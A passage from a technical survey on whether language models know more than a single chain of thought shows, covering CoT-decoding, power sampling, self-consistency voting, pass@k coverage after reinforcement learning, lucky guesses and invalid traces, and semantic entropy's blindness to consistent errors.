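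On the earlier question about Nicolas Cage's birth year, PaLM-2 Large's greedy reply, "odd", scored 0.117. The bare replies "Even" and "Odd" scored 0.207 and 0.198. The two replies that first gave the year, 1964, scored 0.949 and 0.978. Another reply correctly said that he was born in an even year but did not name the year, and it scored 0.0. The method therefore returns a reply that gives the year first, without any outside check on which answer is right.

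Choosing a reply by its gap can also give a different answer from a majority vote. In one math problem, Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, so the correct total is $64. PaLM-2's greedy reply was $60, and three of the alternatives that Wang and Zhou print also gave $60, all with scores below 0.06. The tenth reply worked through the discount and reached $64, with a score of 0.994, but a vote over all these replies would have returned $60.

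The accuracies on GSM8K show how much depends on whether the prompt already asks for reasoning:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| *Bare question* | | |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over 10 sampled replies | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| CoT-decoding | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| *With an instruction to reason* | | |
| Greedy decoding | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Vote over 10 sampled replies | 39.4 | 85.3 |
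| CoT-decoding | 40.2 | 78.6 |
| CoT-decoding, gaps summed for each answer | 48.4 | 87.0 |

When the prompt is only the question, voting over sampled replies gains little because most of them start by stating an answer. Forcing ten different first tokens avoids this. But the greedy reply in this setting is usually a direct answer with no chain of thought, so the experiment mostly compares answering immediately with reasoning first. In the bicycle example, by contrast, the greedy reply was already a chain, and the question was whether other chains were better.

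The lower half of the table, where the prompt includes an instruction to reason, is more relevant to that question. There, PaLM-2 scores 75.1% with greedy decoding, well above its CoT-decoding score on the bare question. The advantage of CoT-decoding over greedy decoding shrinks from 28 points to 3.5, and a plain vote beats CoT-decoding. Most of PaLM-2's original gain evidently came from getting the model to write a chain of any kind. Mistral still gains 23 points from CoT-decoding when given the instruction, so this doesn't explain all the results.

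The gap is good at finding replies that contain reasoning, but it may be much worse at separating good reasoning from bad. Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand, and the reply with the largest gap contained a chain in 88% of cases. But once a model has written "80 − 16 = 64", giving 64 as the answer is little more than copying. A score of 0.994 shows high confidence in the answer given the chain, whether or not the chain is right. Althoubi's result is consistent with this, although it uses a slightly different measure, the log-probability of the answer. In at least one model with a switchable reasoning mode, a high log-probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on.

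Still, the method does better than other ways of choosing among the same ten replies. On those 100 questions, picking the most probable reply scored 37%, below greedy decoding's 44%. Adjusting the probability for length raised the score to 51%, while choosing by the gap scored 72%. On questions about whether celebrities were born in even or odd years, choosing by the gap scored 95%, while neither of the other two rules did better than greedy decoding's 57%.

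Wang and Zhou found that alternative first tokens turned up correct chains when a solution took one or two steps, but that the models struggled with three or more, especially on artificial puzzles unlike most text on the internet. One puzzle asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four, where guessing would score 50%. On multi-step arithmetic, the model often calculated from left to right and ignored the order of operations. Wang and Zhou conclude that worked examples in the prompt teach the model a procedure on such tasks, whereas on ordinary maths problems they mainly bring out one it already has.

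### Sharpening whole texts

Voting works only when answers are short and can match exactly. In *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, Karan and Du (2025) instead try to draw a single better text from a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text. They use power sampling, which sharpens the distribution over whole texts by raising each text's probability to a power, α.

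Power sampling resembles sampling at a low temperature, but a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step, while power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each whole text. In the second invented version of Henry's problem, opening A has probability 0.40 and leads to two texts with probabilities 0.24 and 0.16. Opening B has probability 0.35 and nearly always leads to a single text, which has probability 0.315. Opening C has probability 0.25 and leads to one text.

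- At a temperature of 0.5, A stays the most likely opening, with 46% against 36% for B.
- With α = 2, B overtakes it, with 41% against 34%, because B leads to one strong text and A's probability splits in two.

Karan and Du argue that this works as a kind of planning because it avoids tokens that look good now but lead only to unlikely continuations. The risk in the example is that 18 becomes the most likely answer because B's high-probability text ends in it, even though 25 had the highest total probability under the original model.

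No program can compute these rescaled probabilities directly, because that would mean adding up every possible text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. It starts with a text *x*, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything from there to give a new text *x′*. It accepts the new text with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\; g(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\; g(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

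and otherwise keeps the old one. Here *p* is the probability of a text under the model, and *g*(*x′* | *x*) is the chance that a rewrite of *x* produces *x′*. The *g* terms correct for the fact that rewriting produces some texts more readily than others. After enough rewrites, the results follow the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du set α to 4, build the text in blocks of 192 tokens, and make ten rewriting attempts per block. By their estimate this takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

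They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on HumanEval, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the accuracies were:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

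Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beats it on programming, without changing the model's weights. This supports the view that the base model was already capable of much of what reinforcement learning adds.

The power sampling result is weaker evidence about greedy decoding than it looks. Power sampling adds 25 points on MATH-500, but lowering the temperature alone adds 19 of them. The main comparison has no greedy run, but sampling at a temperature of 0.25 is already fairly close to greedy decoding. Most of the gain is therefore over sampling at a temperature of 1, which Song and colleagues had already found to be a poor way to get a single answer to this sort of question.

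Later work casts doubt on the explanation as well. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that the samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with any realistic amount of computation. Two long passages can differ in probability by an enormous factor, and sharpening raises that factor to the fourth power, so the sampler almost always keeps the more probable text and stays with it. A faster version, Power-SMC, extends many partial texts in parallel and copies the promising ones. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 partial texts, the final population descended from only six distinct beginnings.

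They then replaced Power-SMC with a very simple rule that generates 16 texts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps only copies of the four most probable. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this rule scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. With the version trained to follow instructions, the rule and Power-SMC both scored 76.9%.

Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly, which avoids the sampling problem. The results were mixed:

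- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the best scores of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA.
- Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH-500, below the 46.6% it got from the flawed sampler.
- The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short replies, because short texts tend to be more probable.

If the gains came from the sharpened distribution itself, matching it more closely should have helped more reliably. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers work by picking out texts to which the model already assigns high probability. That is slightly at odds with UL2's results on AQuA, which got worse as beam search searched more thoroughly for a high-probability text. The models may explain the difference, since Talwar and colleagues found that sharpening worked best when a model was already fairly well suited to the task.

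Sharpening whole texts can also make a vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sampled eight chains per question from three small recent models and compared a plain vote with one whose weights imitate power sampling at α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine settings. The largest drop was on olympiad-level maths problems, where the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. In a typical case, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct chain from 0.433 to 0.464, so a single sampled chain would be slightly more likely to be right. But the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 0.132 to trailing it by 0.072, so a vote would be much less likely to be right.

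### Sharpening answers instead

Arzhantsev and colleagues avoid this problem with the method described earlier, which sharpens each answer's total probability. They call it marginal sharpening, and they found a neat way to approximate it. If the power is a whole number *K*, then an answer's sharpened weight is the probability that *K* independent runs would all give that answer:

$$P(a \mid q)^K = \mathbb{E}_{r_1,\dots,r_K}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{K} P(a \mid q, r_i)\right]$$

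The right-hand side is an average over sets of *K* independently sampled traces. In practice, the model writes, say, 32 traces, stopping each one where the reasoning ends, and then writes a single answer. To choose each token of that answer, the program multiplies the probabilities that a candidate token has after each of the 32 traces, so a token is chosen only if it is plausible after all of them. This is approximate, because choosing token by token ignores how later tokens would affect the total.

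Unlike a vote, the method doesn't need two answers to match word for word. That matters for programming, where 32 correct programs may all be different. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the accuracies on MATH-500 and two programming tests were:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Power sampling | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
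| Vote over 32 samples | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Marginal sharpening, 32 traces | 84.0 | 92.7 | 30.3 |

The plain vote remains slightly ahead on mathematics, where answers are short and a program can check whether two expressions are equal. Power sampling does worse there than a single ordinary sample. It is also slow with long traces, taking 115 minutes per HumanEval+ problem, while marginal sharpening takes three. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cuts the original method's waiting time more than tenfold but still targets the distribution over whole texts.

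Some of these gains probably have little to do with better reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a single sample from the same model scores only 29.2% on MATH-500, which suggests that many traces hit the limit before they reach an answer. A method that draws 32 traces has 32 chances to get one that finishes. The problem is smaller at 8,192 tokens, but Arzhantsev and colleagues' results don't show that it is gone.

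### Voting with stronger models

Voting added much less to two recent models than the 18 points it added to PaLM in 2022. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 0.4 points higher with twenty chains than with one. On MATH-500, Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one chain to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 stopped rising after about ten chains and fell slightly beyond fifteen.

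Loo sees this as a sign that voting has become wasteful, which must be true for easy questions. But Pro started at 98%, so it could gain two points at most, and its rise to 99.6% removed four-fifths of its errors. The study is also small, with Flash-Lite tested on 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is a single question. Loo also had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of simply counting votes. The late decline might therefore be due to that second model or to noise.

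Voting still helps where there is room for improvement. Yang and colleagues tested small models more recent than Gemini 2.5, and a plain vote over eight chains beat one sampled chain in all nine settings, by 2 to 13 points. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 59.2% to 64.7% on the olympiad-level problems. The baseline is again a single sample at a temperature of 1, so a comparison with greedy decoding might give different results. Voting can also backfire on individual questions, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found for two small models on most of GPQA Diamond.

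On an easy test, nearly all of a strong model's chains reach the same answer, so combining them can't add much, whatever else the model may know. The shrinking gain therefore doesn't mean that strong models now express everything they know in one chain.

### Better answers and prior knowledge

When one of these methods succeeds, it shows that the model could reach a better answer with the same weights. PaLM's greedy score of 56.5% was therefore not the limit of what it could do. Most of these methods picked the better answer using only the model's own outputs and probabilities, without an answer key.

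As with Henry's trip, though, a correct answer from another chain doesn't show that the model already had that answer before the extra computation. In the problem about Kylar's glasses, the replies that gave $60 straight away had gaps between 0.029 and 0.058, so the model's top two token choices were almost tied. That looks more like a model with no settled answer than one that had worked out $64 but didn't output it. The reply that reached $64 did the arithmetic on the way. Nicolas Cage's birth year is a better candidate for prior knowledge, but the conclusion that the year was even is not.

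*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) shows that a single chain can achieve the same gain without extra computation during decoding, though only after the model's weights are changed. Its method trains a model on its own candidate texts, weighted by the sharpened probabilities of a frozen teacher model. After training, a single generation scored up to 23 points higher on MATH-500 than the untrained model at the same temperature, and 2.4 points higher than published power sampling with 64 candidates. The training signal came from probabilities rather than an answer key, which suggests that the better chains were never far out of the original model's reach. But the trained model still has to write such a chain before it answers, so the gain could come entirely from a change in which chains it tends to write.

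## Counting how often any sample is right

Every method in the previous section has to choose one answer. Coverage, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of *k* samples is right, so scores can be far higher. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 821 olympiad-level maths problems. A single sample was right 10.2% of the time, but with 256 samples per problem the model solved 69.1% of them at least once.

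This appears to be the strongest evidence yet that a model can do much more than a single chain of thought shows, but that depends on how the model reached the rare right answers.

### Estimating coverage from a limited number of samples

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries is right is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *n* samples, at least as many as *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The standard estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

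$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick *k* of the *n* samples, and the top counts the ways to pick *k* that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random batch of *k* contains no right answer. With 2 correct answers in 100 samples, pass@10 is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1 - \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.19$$

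A benchmark score is the average of this figure over all the questions.

Putting the observed rate, 0.02, straight into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives 0.18. This is close to the standard estimate here, but the shortcut is too low on average. The curve $(1-p)^k$ bends upwards, so underestimating *p* raises the estimated failure probability by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. With only ten samples and a true success rate of 10%, the shortcut gives an average of 0.49 for pass@10, while the true value is 0.65. The standard estimate avoids this bias because any *k* of *n* independent samples are themselves *k* independent samples.

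### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Coverage is the main evidence in a dispute about what reinforcement learning does for a model. The training gives a reward of 1 if a program can confirm the final answer and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. For mathematics, they mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME, a very hard US school competition. They also compared two pairs of models on programming and one pair on maths problems with pictures. They drew up to 1,024 samples per question.

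The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME eventually lost their lead.

One training run of Qwen2.5-7B shows the pattern, with scores in per cent:

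| Stage of training | Olympiad-level, 1 sample | Olympiad-level, 256 samples | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

A model can improve on average and still solve fewer problems when given many samples. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so 256 samples per problem are almost certain to solve both. Training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.05%. Single-sample accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this "pass@k inversion" and traces it to problems like the second one, which the base model solves only occasionally.

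Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes existing abilities easier to sample. On AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the original 23. On about fifty consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. The success of power sampling is also consistent with their conclusion.

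The training method may explain this. It reinforces only samples that beat their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every sample fails. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight samples, the size Yue and colleagues used, contains a success less than 1% of the time.

Still, the claim that base models consistently win at large *k* is somewhat stronger than the evidence for it. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms. At *k* = 256, all six versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500, and three did so on the olympiad-level test problems, but no lead exceeded 1.2 points. It would be safer to say that the training barely changed coverage at first and reduced it later.

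### Tasks the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that a model could not do at all before training. They invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

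Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 samples each. Zero successes in 12,800 samples puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000 with 95% confidence. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs didn't improve the model, as one would expect if no program earns a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. This raised the share of fully correct programs above zero, though it stayed below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. Accuracy stayed almost flat for about 450 steps, then rose sharply until the model solved all the test problems.

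The recipe failed on a harder family of problems in the same language, where rewarding partial success never produced a correct program. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its share of correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70% on problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

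In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 samples per problem to find ordinary competition maths problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability. They trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to some of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three tests, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained model solved 226 of the 538 cases in which the starting model had failed all 256 times, but failed on 38 that the starting model had solved.

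Those 226 cases are weaker evidence of new ability than the Manufactoria result. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of these problems may already have been solvable. The scores are also strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to write long traces, got 0% on AIME 2024 with one sample and 16.7% with 256. A tight limit on output length could explain such scores, in which case some problems counted as unsolved because the model's output was cut off.

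These two studies contradict Yue and colleagues less than their titles suggest. When Sun and colleagues gave only an all-or-nothing reward from the start, training failed on problems the model had never solved. The gains in the curriculum study needed a teacher, though it supplied only 20 to 43 worked solutions per round. Yue and colleagues had found that a model trained on a stronger model's traces beat its base model at every *k*, so a gain with a teacher is unsurprising.

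The Manufactoria result refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can do. But the task was unfamiliar and gave partial credit for partly correct programs, whereas the reward for competition maths problems usually depends only on the final answer.

Some results on ordinary mathematics and programming conflict directly with the decline that Yue and colleagues measured. In the curriculum study, plain reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also cites another team's report of gains at *k* up to 1,024. The decline is real for the models Yue and colleagues tested, most from the Qwen2.5 family, but it doesn't happen every time.

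The dispute is also partly about what "beyond the base model" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so a correct solution is never outside the base model's distribution. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large *k*, even random tokens would eventually produce a proof. The phrase can therefore only mean that a solution is too rare to find in a practical number of samples.

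### How far guessing gets

Lucky guesses also raise coverage. On questions with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@10 of $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 0.94. With more possible answers, guessing still raises coverage but needs more samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would solve about 12% of the problems with 128 tries per problem and 64% with 1,024.

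Some answers are also more common than others, which makes informed guessing even more effective. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) built a guesser that doesn't use the problem at all. For every problem, it gives the *k* most common answers in the test's training set. They compared it with repeated sampling on 128 problems from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from.

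The guesser beat every model in the Pythia family, a series of fairly weak open models. Earlier research had reported that Pythia-160M solves 0.27% of these problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. A list of common numbers does better, so the increase is not good evidence of hidden potential in a tiny model.

Llama-3-70B is a different case. With 1,000 tries it solved 97% of the problems and the guesser 73%. Yona and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the remaining room a model fills:

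$$\frac{\text{model's coverage} - \text{guesser's coverage}}{1 - \text{guesser's coverage}}$$

For Llama this is (0.97 − 0.73) / 0.27, or about 0.89, so sampling clearly did better than guessing. But ten samples from Llama followed by 990 guesses from the list solved 91%, so most of the model's contribution came from the first few samples. On a test of factual questions, guessing from the list eventually outperformed the models.

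The comparison slightly favors the list, which never repeats an answer, while a model that samples 1,000 times may produce only a few dozen different ones. A model can therefore score lower than the list at *k* = 1,000 and still be able to solve some of the problems.

### Ruling out lucky answers

One remedy is to choose questions whose answers are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their picture tests, as did *ProxyThinker* (2025). Yue and colleagues also dropped AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally got right without reasoning, which they considered guessable. The comparison between the base and trained models was much the same on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems.

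Another remedy is to keep *k* small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the answer by chance when *k* is very large. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8. However, a small *k* usually misses rare abilities. If a model can solve a problem once in 100 tries, eight samples will find a solution 8% of the time and 256 samples 92% of the time.

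A program is much harder to get right by luck because it has to pass every test. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer checks the whole argument, so there is no separate final answer to guess. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming as in mathematics, which is good evidence that guessing doesn't fully explain the crossover.

For ordinary maths, someone has to read the chains to check the reasoning. Yue and colleagues did this for the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct chain. On the filtered AIME problems, after they set one ambiguous case aside, 5 out of 6 had one. Yona and colleagues read ten of Pythia-12B's chains that reached the right answer and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. One of these nine concerned two cyclists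 who set out towards each other from 13 miles apart. The model made up a distance of 10 miles, wrote "10 = 4x", and concluded that x was 5, which is the correct answer.

The two checks used models of different strength and also measured different things. Yue and colleagues checked whether each problem had at least one correct chain, which is the right test for coverage. Yona and colleagues assessed chains individually, which is more informative about how far to trust a single success.

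Reading chains by hand doesn't scale, so Wen and colleagues used another language model to check them. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if the answer is right and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model classifies the reasoning as correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary coverage, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

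The judge is not very reliable, so its verdicts are weak evidence that many of the base model's late successes were luck. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer unchanged. The DeepSeek judge approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. Two larger judges were no better at catching the changed numbers, though they rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer.

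Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to later steps, so some of the changes may have been harmless. Judges also detect some differences between chains. One of the larger judges approved only 62% of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models, compared with 95% from newer models. Something in the older models' chains evidently lowered its approval rate, perhaps gaps or confusion that are easier to spot than a wrong number. The lead that Wen and colleagues found may therefore reflect a real difference in how well the chains were written, but it can't show how many of the base model's chains were mathematically sound.

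### Right answers from invalid chains

A program can check a chain exactly if it knows the structure of the problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems that records which quantities each step should use. A problem might ask how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees and the number of organs in each. The researchers trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it with greedy decoding on longer problems as well:

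| Operations in the problem | Correct answers, out of 4,096 | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. Their errors showed up only in a comparison with the problem, and usually a step had used the wrong quantity.

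But the check is strict. If the problem says that two quantities are equal and the model uses one where the program requires the other, the trace counts as invalid, though a teacher would probably accept it. The program also rejected traces it couldn't parse, which make up 352 of the 750 invalid ones. The 31.6% therefore probably overstates how often the reasoning was unsound. All arithmetic in iGSM also wraps around at 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero is right about 15% of the time. This makes a wrong step more likely to end in the right answer than in a problem with many possible answers.

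The direction of the trend is easier to trust than its size, because it follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose sound chains always give the right answer and unsound ones reach it 1% of the time. If half of a model's chains are sound, about 1% of its right answers come from unsound chains. If only one chain in 1,000 is sound, the figure is 91%. Puduppully and colleagues didn't sample repeatedly, but large-*k* coverage depends on problems where right answers are rare, and on those problems a right answer is the weakest evidence that the chain behind it was sound.

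### What a success or a failure can establish

Sampling can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because failures only put an upper limit on the success rate. If *K* independent samples all fail, the success rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/K}$ with 95% confidence. Cai and colleagues calculate that this limit is about 1.2% after 256 failures. After 1,000 failures it is 0.3%, and it never reaches zero, however many samples fail.

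The limit also holds only for the prompt and settings used. Taşaltı and colleagues gave two Qwen3.5 models the 2026 AIME problems in English. When they raised the maximum output length from about 16,000 to about 64,000 tokens, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. With the longer outputs, the models reached the right answer at least once on nearly all the problems they had failed before. On factual questions, a model may also rank the right answer first even though it never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

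A success is more informative, but its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to happen by chance. Random guessing would produce about one right answer in 1,000 samples on an AIME problem, whereas one correct program in 1,000, on a task with many demanding tests, is good evidence that the model can sometimes write such a program. Much of the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's 10.2% and 69.1% may well reflect real but occasional ability of this kind, though we can't tell how much from those two figures alone.

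Even a sound solution is weak evidence that the model knows the answer if it turns up only once in 1,000 samples. The researcher finds it by comparing all the samples with an answer key, which the model doesn't have, and a vote among the samples would almost certainly return a different answer.

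## When sampled chains agree on a wrong answer

Agreement among sampled chains would be a convenient measure of what a model knows, because counting matching answers requires no answer key. If 39 of 40 chains answer 25 to the problem about Henry's bicycle trip, the model seems to know the answer. If only 15 chains answer 25 and the rest give various other answers, it seems to be guessing.

Wang and colleagues introduced voting in 2022 and, in the same paper, suggested treating low agreement among chains as a sign of low confidence. They found that accuracy on GSM8K was closely correlated with the share of chains that reached the winning answer. Many later systems also accept an answer because most samples agree on it, which is a riskier inference.

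### Semantic entropy

It is easy to check whether two numbers match, but harder to check whether two sentences mean the same thing. A model that says "Paris" in half of its samples and "It's Paris" in most of the others isn't uncertain about the capital of France. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. Their method samples several answers, groups the ones that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

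$$SE(q) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\,\log P(c \mid q)$$

Here *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Two answers go into the same group if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other, given the question. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", it joins "Paris" in a group with a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing.

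Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method with ten samples per question in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

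Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that change from one sample to the next. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, perhaps because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

### Errors that appear in every sample

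Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this method misses. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the greedy one. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on a set of science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repeated answers more likely than a temperature of 1 does, so for some of these errors the samples might not all agree at the higher temperature.

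They then tested how well four methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the AUROC scores were:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

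Semantic entropy collapses almost by definition, because when every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is close to zero, as it is for an answer the model knows well. The probe's result is more interesting because it means the hidden states still contain some sign of the error when the samples contain none. But a probe can also score above chance by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

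Repeated errors make up most of the mistakes in some stronger models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They presented each question in several versions, for example with the options reordered or the text translated, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. This differs from resampling one prompt, but a wrong answer that recurs across versions is unlikely to result from the phrasing of one prompt.

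| Consistency | Cases | Share wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 5.8% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 33.7% | 40% |

A highly consistent answer is therefore much less likely to be wrong. But about 90% of the cases are highly consistent, so they still account for most of the errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every version. A company that checked only the inconsistent answers would find 40% of the errors.

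### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting removes the occasional correct answer that a single chain would have given. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measures how often this happens on GPQA Diamond's 198 science questions, with 64 samples per question from each of two small models:

| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote over 64 | Questions that voting made worse |
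|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

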